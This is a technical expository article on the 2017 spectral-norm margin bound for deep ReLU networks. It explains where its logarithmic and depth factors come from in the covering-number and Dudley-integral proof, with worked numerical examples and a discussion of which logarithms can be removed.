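# Logarithmic and depth factors in spectral-norm generalisation bounds for deep ReLU networks since 2017

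## What does a spectral-norm generalisation bound say?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Useful bounds are hard to find for large neural networks, which often have more adjustable weights than training examples and can fit even random labels perfectly. A theorem that only counts weights therefore gives no meaningful limit. Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a norm-based bound that depends on the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. This bound is still the usual point of comparison. For example, Nong and Ledent (2026) restate it in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*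 before presenting their own results.

The 2017 bound contains two logarithms and a factor that grows with depth, in addition to the spectral norms and the margins. It is not obvious whether these additional factors reflect a property of deep networks or are only by-products of the proof. Answering that requires an exact statement of the bound, which first requires some definitions.

### Networks, errors and margins

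A feed-forward network of depth L turns an input vector into an output vector in L steps. Step i multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix A_i and then applies a fixed function to each coordinate. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each row of A_i holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The maximum width h is the largest number of neurons in any layer, or the number of input coordinates if that is larger. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

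The training error is the share of the n training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. For a network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the two differ only by sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. But a trained network's weights depend on the sample, and Nagarajan (2021) explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that they may therefore look misleadingly good on it. The usual solution is a uniform convergence bound, which holds for every function in a class at once and so covers whichever one training picks. This adds a term that grows with the richness of the class.

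The margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. If the outputs are 7, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the example. Counting mistakes gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. Most of the standard techniques need a loss without jumps, so theorists use the ramp loss instead. For a chosen γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and falls linearly in between. With γ = 2, margins of 3, 1 and −1 give losses of 0, ½ and 1.

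The ramp loss is never below the mistake count, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the test error. It is never above the margin loss, which counts every example with a margin below γ. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) describes this standard device. A larger γ makes more training examples count as failures, but a smaller γ makes the ramp steeper, and the penalty for the richness of the class grows as 1/γ.

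### Why the margin needs a scale

The margin of a ReLU network is uninformative on its own because it depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, a property called positive homogeneity. Multiplying every weight matrix in an L-layer network by c > 0 therefore multiplies all the outputs, and so all the margins, by c^L. In a ten-layer network, doubling the weights makes every margin 1,024 times larger without changing any prediction.

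*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about weight norms. Dividing all the weights by one number can make the norms as small as one likes without changing the errors, so small norms alone are not evidence of good generalisation either. The cross-entropy loss, a common training objective, can approach zero only if the outputs go to infinity, so once the training error is zero, the norms mostly reflect how long the optimiser ran. Bartlett and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments, where raw margins looked much the same for real and random labels.

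The remedy is to divide the margin by a quantity that scales in the same way. A natural one is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and a matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer network multiplies both the margin and this product by 1,024, so their ratio does not change. The margin changes at most twice as fast as the output vector, so half this ratio is also a lower bound on how far an input with margin γ must move before its predicted label can change.

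A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee much by itself. Neyshabur and colleagues quote a result of von Luxburg and Bousquet that, for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension. Neural networks are a much more restricted class, and a useful bound has to exploit that. The 2017 bound does so through a correction factor that uses a second norm of each weight matrix.

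### Norms of a weight matrix

Five measures of a matrix recur in this literature. The example for each is the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. Here it is 4.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is 5.
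- The (2,1) norm, as used here, is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, one row per neuron. Here it is 3 + 4 = 7.
- The Schatten p-norm is the p-norm of the list of singular values. Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and p = ∞ the spectral norm; p = 1 gives the "trace norm", here 7.
- The stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, here 25/16, or about 1.6. It is at least 1 and at most the rank.

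For an h × h matrix, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and √h times the spectral norm, and the (2,1) norm is between 1 and √h times the Frobenius norm. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix reaches both upper limits, with a spectral norm of 1, a Frobenius norm of about 31.6 and a (2,1) norm of 1,000. A bound stated in terms of (2,1) norms can therefore depend heavily on the width h even though h does not appear in it.

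### The richness of a class of functions

Most upper bounds use Rademacher complexity. Each of the n data points gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the highest correlation between these signs and the outputs of any function in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. It is 0 for a class with a single function and at least 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the data. For linear predictors with a weight vector of length at most M, on inputs of length at most B, the complexity is of order MB/√n, regardless of how many coordinates the inputs have. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) take this result as the model for what they would like to prove for deep networks.

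One way to bound Rademacher complexity, used by Bartlett and colleagues, is through covering numbers. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of elements needed so that every function in the class is within distance ε of at least one of them on the data. For example, if the class is the constant functions with values between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest gap between outputs, then the covering number at ε = 0.05 is 10, achieved by the constants 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The logarithm of the covering number is called the metric entropy, which in this example is ln 10, or about 2.3.

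Lower bounds often use the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points on which the class can realise every pattern of high and low outputs, where high and low mean at least ε above or below a threshold. The constant functions above have fat-shattering dimension 1 for any ε up to ½, because a constant can be high or low at one point but can't be high at one point and low at another. This dimension gives a lower limit on the number of examples that any learning method needs to work for every possible data distribution.

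Rademacher complexity and fat-shattering dimension can give different estimates of how many examples a class needs. Vardi and colleagues show this with linear predictors whose weights have length at most R, on inputs of length at most 1. Getting the Rademacher complexity below ε takes on the order of (R/ε)² examples, while the fat-shattering dimension is on the order of (R/ε)² or the input dimension, whichever is smaller. With R = 100, ε = 1 and ten input coordinates, the first quantity is roughly 10,000 and the second roughly 10. They differ because Rademacher complexity grows with the range of the outputs, while a bounded loss such as the ramp loss does not change with how far the outputs go beyond γ. So proving that a class of networks has large Rademacher complexity does not prove that it needs many examples.

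### The 2017 bound

Write s_i for the spectral norm of A_i. Before seeing the data, choose a reference matrix M_i for each layer, and write b_i for the (2,1) norm of the difference A_i − M_i. The spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

R = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L) × [ (b_1/s_1)^(2/3) + (b_2/s_2)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The first bracket is the limit on the Lipschitz constant and the second is the correction factor. Theorem 1.1 of Bartlett and colleagues concerns n training examples that come independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of the given shape and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

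test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln(h) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all n inputs. If every input has length at most B, then ‖X‖ is at most B√n and the main term becomes BR ln(h)/(γ√n), which is how later authors usually quote it. Since the inequality holds simultaneously for all γ and all weights, one can train the network first and then choose the γ that gives the smallest bound.

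The reference matrices M_i let the bound measure the weights' distance from a sensible starting point instead of from zero. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. For an ordinary network they set M_i to zero, so b_i is the (2,1) norm of A_i.

The symbol Õ, or "soft-O", hides constants and logarithms, and the appendix of the 2017 paper makes it possible to see which. For a class of networks with limits on the norms set in advance, the main term is

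72 × ln(2h) × ln(n) × ‖X‖ R / (γn),

and there is a further 8/n. So the logarithm of the width is visible in the theorem, while the logarithm of the sample size has disappeared into the Õ. A trained network, however, has whatever norms training gave it. To cover that case Bartlett and colleagues apply the result to a whole grid of possible norms and margins and share out the failure probability δ among them. This doubles the constant to 144 and adds 1/L to each norm in the formula. It also puts extra terms next to ln(1/δ) under the last square root, among them two logarithms for every layer. The square root consequently grows with depth too, though slowly, and the product of spectral norms does not multiply it.

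### A ten-layer example

Consider a network of ten square layers of width 1,000, with B = γ = 1 and all reference matrices zero. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 2, so its stable rank is 4, and its rows all have the same Euclidean norm.

Each row has length 2/√1,000, about 0.063, so the thousand rows give a (2,1) norm of √4,000, about 63.2. The correction factor is a sum of ten equal terms raised to the power 3/2, which gives 10^(3/2) × √4,000 = 2,000. The product of the spectral norms is 1, so the spectral complexity is also 2,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of the bound is 2,000/√n.

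An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1 is uninformative. The bound can fall below 1 only if n exceeds four million, and reducing the term to 0.1 takes 400 million examples.

Again ignoring constants and logarithms, *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2012) gives the corresponding number for a linear classifier with weights of length at most 1. It is about B²/(γ²ε²) examples for an excess error of ε, which is 100 when ε = 0.1. An older method counts parameters through the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues quote a bound on the VC dimension that is proportional to the depth times the number of weights, which comes to 100 million for ten million weights in ten layers. The norm-based count of four million is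 lower, but still enormous for a network whose layers never stretch anything.

Restoring the constants and logarithms raises the limit on the error rate at four million examples from 1 to 72 × ln(2,000) × ln(4,000,000), or about 8,300. The error term drops below 1 only at about 1.5 × 10^15 examples. The two logarithms account for a factor of about 115 of the 8,300. Because the error term shrinks only as 1/√n, any such factor multiplies the required sample size by its square. The last square root, with all its extra terms for unknown norms, is only about 0.016 at four million examples and δ = 0.01.

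The bound also depends on how the weights are spread over the neurons. Suppose each matrix had four non-zero rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The spectral norm would still be 1 and the Frobenius norm still 2, but the (2,1) norm would fall from 63.2 to 4. The spectral complexity would be about 126, and 16,000 examples would be enough instead of four million. The whole difference comes from the (2,1) norm, which is how the width enters the correction factor.

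### Four factors

Apart from the input norm, the margin and the shape of the individual matrices, the size of the bound depends on four things.

- The logarithm of the sample size, hidden in the soft-O. In the example it is about 15 at four million examples.
- The logarithm of the width, about 7.6 in the example.
- The depth factor, meaning explicit growth with the number of layers, apart from growth through the product of norms.
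- The product of the spectral norms.

The bound depends on depth through its correction factor, which is easy to overlook because L appears in the formula only as the number of terms in a sum and a product. Bartlett and colleagues describe the bound as having no dependence on the number of layers outside logarithms. Golowich and colleagues point out that the (2,1) norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm. With zero reference matrices, every term in the sum is therefore at least 1, so the sum is at least L and the correction factor is at least L^(3/2). Even if the product of norms stays constant, the bound becomes trivial once the depth reaches the order of n^(1/3), which is about a hundred layers for a million examples. In the ten-layer network, L^(3/2) is 31.6, and the (2,1) norms contribute the remaining factor of 63.2. The correction factor can be smaller than L^(3/2) if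 the network stays very close to non-zero reference matrices, since b_i then measures a distance that may be much smaller than s_i.

The product of spectral norms is harmless in the example only because every norm is exactly 1. Nong and Ledent stress that the bound grows exponentially with depth if every layer's norm is even slightly above 1. At 1.1 per layer, the product is 2.6 for ten layers and 117 for fifty. At 2 per layer, the ten-layer network would need about a million times as many examples, roughly 4 × 10^12, if its margins stayed at 1. Simply doubling the weights, however, would multiply both the margins and the product by 1,024 and leave the bound unchanged. The exponential growth therefore loosens the bound when the spectral norms rise with depth and the margins on real data don't grow as much as the product.

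## Where do the logarithms and the depth factor come from in the 2017 proof?

The proof starts from a standard inequality about Rademacher complexity. For a fixed class of networks and a fixed margin γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a test error of at most its average ramp loss on the training data, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The rest of the proof estimates the Rademacher complexity, and nearly all the extra factors come from that estimate.

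Bartlett and colleagues estimate the network's Rademacher complexity with covering numbers. They cover the outputs of a single layer, combine the layers, and convert the covering number of the whole network into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. Finally, they extend the result from norms fixed in advance to whatever norms training produces. Covering numbers also help when there are many classes. Earlier analyses mostly bounded the complexity of each output separately, which introduced a factor of √k for k classes. Covering the whole output vector avoids that factor.

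### Covering one layer by sampling

When a layer with d inputs and m neurons receives fixed inputs on the n examples, its weight matrix A produces an m × n table of numbers, with one row per neuron and one column per example. We want a finite list of tables such that every A with (2,1) norm at most b produces a table within ε of one on the list. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all entries, so ε = 0.1√n corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per example.

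Bartlett and colleagues use a sampling lemma that Gilles Pisier published in 1980 and credited to Bernard Maurey. According to *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023), which relies on the same lemma, Tong Zhang first applied it to covering numbers in 2002. Rounding every weight to a grid would be simpler, but as Bartlett and colleagues point out about an older proof, it makes the metric entropy proportional to the number of weights, so the bound would again depend on the parameter count.

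The output table is a sum of dm simple tables. The table for neuron i and input coordinate j is zero except in row i, which holds coordinate j of all n examples multiplied by the weight A_ij. Rescaling every simple table to the same length, b‖X‖, where X here denotes the layer's inputs, turns the sum into a weighted average of the rescaled tables. The share of table (i, j) is |A_ij| times the length of the jth input coordinate over the n examples, divided by b‖X‖.

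These shares must add up to at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shares of neuron i add up to at most the Euclidean length of its weights divided by b. Summing these limits over the neurons gives the (2,1) norm of A divided by b, which is at most 1. This is how the (2,1) norm enters the bound. If the shares add up to less than 1, equal shares of a piece and its negative can make up the difference without changing the average.

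Next, we draw k pieces at random with replacement, using the shares as probabilities. The expected value of their average equals the output table. Because the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between the average and the table is at most b²‖X‖²/k. At least one outcome has a squared distance no larger than the expected value, so some choice of k pieces has an average within b‖X‖/√k of the output table. With k = b²‖X‖²/ε², rounded up, that distance is at most ε.

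The rescaled pieces, or atoms, do not depend on the size of the weights. There are only 2dm of them: one for each neuron, input coordinate and sign. At most (2dm)^k different averages are therefore possible, and the metric entropy of the layer is at most

k ln(2dm), or about (b²‖X‖²/ε²) × ln(2dm).

Since d and m are at most h, the logarithm is at most ln(2h²), which is the source of the logarithm of the width. It arises because each of the k draws selects one atom, and a wider layer has more atoms to choose from. The number of draws depends on the width only through the norm b.

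*Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) relates the argument to randomised matrix multiplication, which approximates a matrix product well from a random sample of its terms. In the ten-layer example, with a million examples and a typical error of 0.1, the first layer has a squared (2,1) norm of 4,000, so k is 400,000. The logarithm of the number of atoms, two million, is 14.5. Multiplying this by k gives an entropy of 5.8 million.

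This count is larger than necessary, because the average does not depend on the order of the draws. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) counts only unordered selections when it covers convolutional layers. Counting this way would reduce the 5.8 million to about 1.1 million.

### The choice of norm

The covering lemma in the 2017 paper holds for a family of norms. Replacing the (2,1) norm with the Frobenius norm adds a factor of m to the entropy, which becomes √m in the final bound. The two versions agree when all the rows of a matrix have the same length, as in the ten-layer example, where both give 63.2 (√1,000 × 2). The (2,1) version is better when most of the weight is in a few neurons. For the earlier matrix with four non-zero rows, it gives 4, while the Frobenius version still gives 63.2.

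The first preprint used a third norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. It is never smaller than the (2,1) norm and can be larger by a factor of √d. If every entry in the example's matrices had absolute value 0.002, which is compatible with a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 2, the entrywise norm would be 2,000. The preprint's bound would then be 31.6 times as large and would need 1,000 times as many examples. Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless kept the entrywise norm in the figures of the final version. They report that swapping the norms made a negligible difference to their experiments, which compare margin distributions and do not depend on the absolute size of the bound.

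### Passing errors through the layers

The inputs to the second layer are the outputs of the first, so they change with the first layer's weights. The proof handles this by induction. For each element of the first layer's cover, it treats the approximate outputs as fixed inputs and builds a new cover of the second layer for them. It then does the same for the third layer, and so on. If the first cover has N₁ elements and each second-layer cover has at most N₂, there are at most N₁N₂ combinations, so the entropies, which are the logarithms of the cover sizes, add.

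Errors accumulate from layer to layer. If the inputs to layer i already contain an error, the true weights multiply its size by at most the spectral norm s_i, and replacing the true weights with approximate ones adds a new error. The ReLU cannot increase either error. With spectral norms of 2 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the total error is at most 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three.

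An error made at layer i therefore reaches the output multiplied by at most the spectral norms of all later layers. The spectral norms of the earlier layers matter too, because they limit how large the inputs to layer i can be, and larger inputs need more draws. Let ε_i now stand for the error that layer i causes at the network's output. Combining the two effects, the entropy of layer i is at most ln(2h²) × c_i²/ε_i², where

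c_i = ‖X‖ × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L) × b_i/s_i,

and ‖X‖ refers to the network's original inputs. So the product of spectral norms already appears in the cover of each individual layer.

The limit on the size of the inputs holds only if the approximate layers obey the same norm limits as the true ones, and an average of atoms may violate those limits. Because the set of permitted outputs is convex, one can fix this by projecting each average onto the set, which moves it no further from any permitted output. To handle the reference matrices M_i, the proof covers the difference A_i − M_i and then shifts the whole cover by the contribution of M_i, which leaves the cover's size unchanged.

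### Why the depth factor is L^(3/2)

The total error at the output may not exceed ε, but the proof is free to divide it among the layers. The best division minimises

c_1²/ε_1² + c_2²/ε_2² + … + c_L²/ε_L², subject to ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_L = ε.

At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of error from one layer to another cannot change the sum. The derivative with respect to ε_i, which is −2c_i²/ε_i³, must therefore be the same for every layer, so ε_i is proportional to c_i^(2/3). Write S for the sum of all the c_i^(2/3). Then ε_i = ε c_i^(2/3)/S, and each term of the sum becomes c_i^(2/3) S²/ε². Adding them up gives

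S³/ε² = (c_1^(2/3) + c_2^(2/3) + … + c_L^(2/3))³/ε².

The best division of the error across layers gives the exponent 2/3 inside the bracket of the spectral complexity, and a cube outside the bracket in the entropy bound. The Rademacher complexity depends on the square root of the entropy, so the cube becomes the exponent 3/2 in the spectral complexity. For the whole network, the entropy is at most ln(2h²)‖X‖²R²/ε², where R is the spectral complexity.

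For example, with two layers, c_1 = 1, c_2 = 8 and ε = 1, dividing the error equally gives a sum of 4 × (1 + 64) = 260. The best division allows the first layer an error of 1/5 and the second 4/5, which reduces the sum to 125.

If all L layers have the same c, the best division of the error is equal. Each layer may then cause an error of only ε/L, which multiplies its entropy by L². Adding up the L entropies gives L³c²/ε², and the square root of L³ is L^(3/2). A factor of L comes from sharing the error, and a further √L from adding the entropies. In the ten-layer example, each layer's entropy becomes 100 times as large, summing over ten layers raises the factor to 1,000, and the square root of 1,000 is the 31.6 found earlier.

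Both parts rest on worst-case reasoning. The first assumes that the errors of all the layers could point in the same direction at the output, which the proof does not rule out. If the errors were always at right angles, their squares would add, each layer could be allowed an error of ε/√L, and the same calculation would give a depth factor of L. The second part lets each layer's weights vary independently of the other layers' weights. Telgarsky (2021), one of the 2017 authors, gives a simplified account in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* and names this lack of coordination between layers as one source of looseness. The lecture notes also state that the correction factor can be as large as h × L^(3/2) when the reference matrices are zero, and describe the bound as "loose in practice".

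In a reply to a referee, quoted in the paper's online NIPS 2017 reviews, the authors described their aim as a bound with "no explicit scaling in the number of layers", that is, without a depth factor.

For the ten-layer network with a million examples and a typical error of 0.1, the entropy bound is 5.8 billion, a thousand times the figure for the first layer alone. At this sample size and scale, a much cruder cover that assumes nothing about the network gives a smaller bound. Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so rounding each one to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 achieves the same accuracy for any class of functions. The entropy of this cover is a million times ln 5, or 1.6 million.

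### Dudley's integral and the logarithm of the sample size

The remaining step uses entropy to bound Rademacher complexity, and its basic tool is Massart's lemma. For a set of N vectors of length at most M, the largest inner product with a vector of n random signs is on average at most M√(2 ln N). Dividing this average by n gives the Rademacher complexity of the set.

The simplest approach applies the lemma to a cover at one scale and adds the approximation error. With an entropy proportional to 1/ε², the best single scale gives a bound that decreases only as n^(−1/4). Dudley's entropy integral improves this to 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, by combining covers at many scales.

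The method approximates each function by an element of a very coarse cover, then by an element of a cover twice as fine, and so on. Each function is then a sum of corrections between neighbouring scales, plus a small remainder. If the finer of two neighbouring covers has scale ε and N elements, a correction between them has length at most 3ε and can take at most N² values. By Massart's lemma, this pair of scales contributes at most 6ε√(ln N).

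If the entropy is Q/ε² for some constant Q, each scale ε contributes 6ε × (√Q/ε) = 6√Q. This does not depend on ε, so the total is proportional to the number of scales. Bartlett and colleagues start at √n, the largest length that a vector of n ramp losses can have, and halve the scale until they reach 1/n. With a million examples, that takes about 30 halvings. The number of halvings is proportional to log n, which is why the logarithm of n appears in the bound.

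In the integral form of the argument, the Rademacher complexity is at most

4α/√n + (12/n) × ∫ (√Q/ε) dε = 4α/√n + (12√Q/n) × ln(√n/α),

where the integral runs from the cutoff α to √n. With α = 1/n, the logarithm is (3/2) ln n. This also explains the constant 72 in the published lemma. The opening inequality contributes a factor of 2. The ramp loss can change by 2/γ for every unit of change in the network's output, which contributes another 2. Dudley's integral contributes 12, the cutoff 3/2, and 2 × 2 × 12 × 3/2 = 72. The first term, 4α/√n, accounts for the additional 8/n.

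The logarithm appears because the entropy grows as 1/ε², which is the borderline rate. If it grew more slowly as ε shrinks, the coarse scales would dominate and the sum would stay bounded, while faster growth would make the fine scales dominate and add a power of n to the bound. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) obtains the logarithm from the same borderline integral.

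Bartlett and colleagues set the cutoff α to 1/n because it is simple and sufficient, but they note that α = 3√(Q/n) minimises the expression. The better cutoff replaces (3/2) ln n with 1 + ln(n/(3√Q)), which is much smaller when the bound is close to 1, because √Q is then not far below n. For the ten-layer network, the error term would fall below 1 at about 3 × 10^12 examples instead of 1.5 × 10^15, although a factor of 4 in this improvement comes from the form of the width logarithm rather than the cutoff. For fixed norms, √Q grows as √n, so the new expression still increases as half of ln n.

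The conversion step is sound. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of Dudley's bound. The 2017 version of the lemma assumes that the class contains the zero function, but a class of ramp losses may not. *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026), which reuses the lemma, notes that adding the zero function increases each covering number by at most one and so affects only constants.

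Dudley's integral cannot be responsible for the depth factor either. Telgarsky cites a lower bound by Sudakov which shows that the integral, when computed with the exact covering numbers, is within logarithmic factors of the true Rademacher complexity. So if L^(3/2) is too large, the excess must come from the estimate of the covering numbers, which adds up the layers' errors and entropies.

### The main term in numbers

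For the ten-layer network with one million examples and norm limits set in advance, the main term of the published bound is the product of the following factors.

| Factor | Origin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Opening inequality, ramp loss, Dudley's integral and cutoff | 72 |
| ln(2h) | Number of atoms in the sampling argument | 7.6 |
| ln n | Number of scales in Dudley's integral | 13.8 |
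| L^(3/2) | Sharing the error and adding the entropies | 31.6 |
| (2,1) norm divided by spectral norm | Number of draws in the sampling argument | 63.2 |
| Product of spectral norms | Passing errors and inputs through the layers | 1 |
| B/(γ√n) | Input size, margin and sample size | 0.001 |

The product is about 15,000, but it must be below 1 to be useful. The two logarithms alone multiply the bound by about 100, which multiplies the required number of examples by about 10,000.

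About half of that factor of 100 arises because the lemma in the paper states a larger logarithm than its derivation gives. The entropy contains ln(2h²), and Dudley's integral takes the square root of the entropy, which gives √ln(2h²), or 3.8 at width 1,000. The lemma instead states ln(2h), which is 7.6. With the derived value, the logarithms multiply the bound by about 53 and the required sample size by about 2,800. Together, the constant and the two logarithms contribute a factor of about 7,600 as published, or 3,800 as derived, which in either case is more than the 2,000 from the depth factor and the (2,1) norms combined.

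### Norms that training chooses

So far, the norm limits s_i and b_i have been constants chosen in advance. For a trained network, the proof uses the grid of possible norms and margins described earlier, whose cells have width 1/L along each layer's two norms.

The failure probabilities of all the cells must add up to at most δ. The kth cell along one norm's axis gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), and these shares add up to 1 over all k. A cell's total share is the product of its shares along every axis. Since the bound depends on the logarithm of the failure probability, this product becomes a sum with two terms per layer. The last square root in the bound, which was 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), increases by order √(L ln L/n) if the norms do not grow with L.

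With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the square root rises from about 0.005 to 0.031 in the ten-layer network. In a network of a hundred such layers, the square root would need about 12,000 examples to fall below 1 if only the terms for the layers' norms counted. The main term would need four billion, even without its constant and logarithms, so this second dependence on depth is minor.

The grid has a larger effect on the main term. Rounding a norm up to the edge of its cell can add as much as 1/L to that norm. In the example, nine spectral norms of 1 become 1.1 each, and their product rises from 1 to 2.4. The constant also doubles to 144, so the main term becomes 4.7 times as large. The cells have to shrink as L grows, because with cells of a fixed width the increase from rounding would be exponential in L. With the shrinking cells, if every spectral norm is 1, rounding increases the product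 by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, at any depth.

Bartlett and colleagues mention that they could improve the bound slightly by first rescaling the layers to have equal spectral norms, which does not change what a ReLU network computes. They decided against it because the rescaled matrices are harder to compare with non-zero reference matrices. Their soft-O hides the extra terms for the layers. They justify this by taking a limit in which the norms go to infinity, so that the logarithm of the product of spectral norms grows as fast as these terms. In the ten-layer example that logarithm is zero, and only the full formula in the appendix shows how large the terms are.

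### Questions the authors left open

Bartlett and colleagues end the 2017 paper by asking whether other norms for the layers would give better bounds on practical networks, whether an average measured on data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearities, and whether better lower bounds could rule out such improvements. The induction over layers allows other norms, provided that one norm limits how far a layer can stretch its input and the other allows the layer to be covered. Their lower bound contains the product of the spectral norms but nothing that corresponds to the correction factor, so it leaves open whether the depth factor and the (2,1) norms are necessary.

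They also note that the theorem applies to networks with large margins relative to their norms, but does not show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such networks.

An older technique called peeling, which removes one layer at a time, proves bounds for other norms using Rademacher complexity alone, without covering numbers. Four years after the 2017 proof, Telgarsky wrote that it was still unclear how to obtain exactly the 2017 bound by peeling, and called that "a little eerie".

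## Which of the logarithms can be removed?

The logarithms of the sample size and the width in the 2017 bound are both largely by-products of the proof. A PAC-Bayes proof avoids the logarithm of the sample size. With one sharper inequality, it also avoids the logarithm of the width, but only for a coarser norm than the (2,1) norm. For convolutional networks with max-pooling, however, some dependence on the logarithm of the width is unavoidable.

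### The cutoff in Dudley's integral

Let Q/ε² again be the limit on the metric entropy of the ramp losses, and write q for 12√Q/n, which is what Dudley's integral would give if its logarithm were 1. With the better cutoff that Bartlett and colleagues mention but do not use, the bound on the Rademacher complexity is

(12√Q/n) × (1 + ln(n/(3√Q))) = q × (1 + ln(4/q)).

The sample size now appears only through q. Up to constants, the logarithm of n has become the logarithm of the reciprocal of the bound, so this factor depends on the desired accuracy rather than on the number of examples needed to reach it.

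The error bound contains twice the Rademacher complexity, so an error term of 1 requires q to be about 0.11, which makes the factor in brackets 4.6. An error term of 0.1 requires q to be about 0.0068, which makes the factor 7.4. The published factor, (3/2) ln n, is 21 for a million examples and 41 for 10^12.

For any fixed accuracy, the required sample size is proportional to the squared spectral complexity, with no logarithm of n. It still grows somewhat faster with accuracy than it would at a pure 1/√n rate, so reducing the error term from 1 to 0.1 takes about 260 times as many examples instead of 100 times as many.

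### The critical exponent

A logarithm remains because entropy of order 1/ε² is the borderline case for Dudley's integral. For entropy of order 1/ε^p, the integral gives a complexity bound that decreases as 1/√n when p is below 2 and as n^(−1/p) when p is above 2.

All three cases occur in a theorem from *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023). The theorem covers functions of k variables with a bounded Lipschitz constant, whose entropy grows as 1/ε^k. This class's contribution to the bound decreases as 1/√n for k = 1, (ln n)/√n for k = 2 and n^(−1/k) for larger k. The full logarithm for k = 2 is too large in the classic case of random points in a square, where Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády proved in 1984 that the true order is √(ln n)/√n.

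Linear predictors also have an entropy bound with the critical exponent: for weights of length at most M and inputs of length at most B, Vardi and colleagues quote a bound of order M²B²/ε², times another logarithm. Dudley's integral would turn this into a Rademacher complexity bound with logarithms, but a direct calculation gives a bound without them. For a fixed choice of the random signs, the best weight vector points in the direction of the signed sum of the inputs, so the maximum is M times the length of that sum. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel on average and the mean squared length is ‖X‖², so the mean length is at most ‖X‖. After division by n, the complexity is at most M‖X‖/n, which is at most MB/√n.

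The geometry of this example explains where Dudley's integral is loose. The output vectors that linear predictors can produce on n examples form an ellipsoid, whose half-axes are M times the singular values of the data matrix. Michel Talagrand, who developed much of the modern theory of such suprema, used ellipsoids as a standard example of sets for which Dudley's integral is loose.

Suppose M = 1 and there are a million singular values, with squares 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The entropy then grows as 1/ε² over a wide range of scales. Divide the axes into about 20 blocks, each twice as long as the one before. The squares in each block add up to roughly 0.7, so a block on its own would contribute about 0.83 to the maximum. Dudley's method in effect adds these contributions and arrives at about 17. But the blocks share a weight vector of total length 1, so the squares of their contributions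 add instead. The squares total 14.4, which makes the true value about √14.4, or 3.8. In general, Dudley's method overestimates the maximum by a factor of order √(ln n).

### What generic chaining would need

Talagrand's generic chaining takes this trade-off into account. It divides the set of output vectors into successively smaller cells, with at most 2^(2^m) cells at level m. For each output vector, one multiplies the diameter of its cell at level m by 2^(m/2) and adds up the results over all levels. The largest such sum over all output vectors, minimised over the choice of cells, is called γ₂. Dudley's integral corresponds to taking the largest diameter at each level before adding, which can give a much larger total, as it does for the ellipsoid.

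The majorizing measure theorem states that γ₂ is within constant factors of the Gaussian complexity, which is the Rademacher complexity with standard normal numbers in place of random signs. So for Gaussian complexity, generic chaining never loses a logarithm if one can find good enough cells, but finding them is the hard part. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) describes the theorem as a complete geometric understanding only "in principle". It also mentions the indirect route of finding another functional that satisfies the same "growth condition" as the Gaussian complexity.

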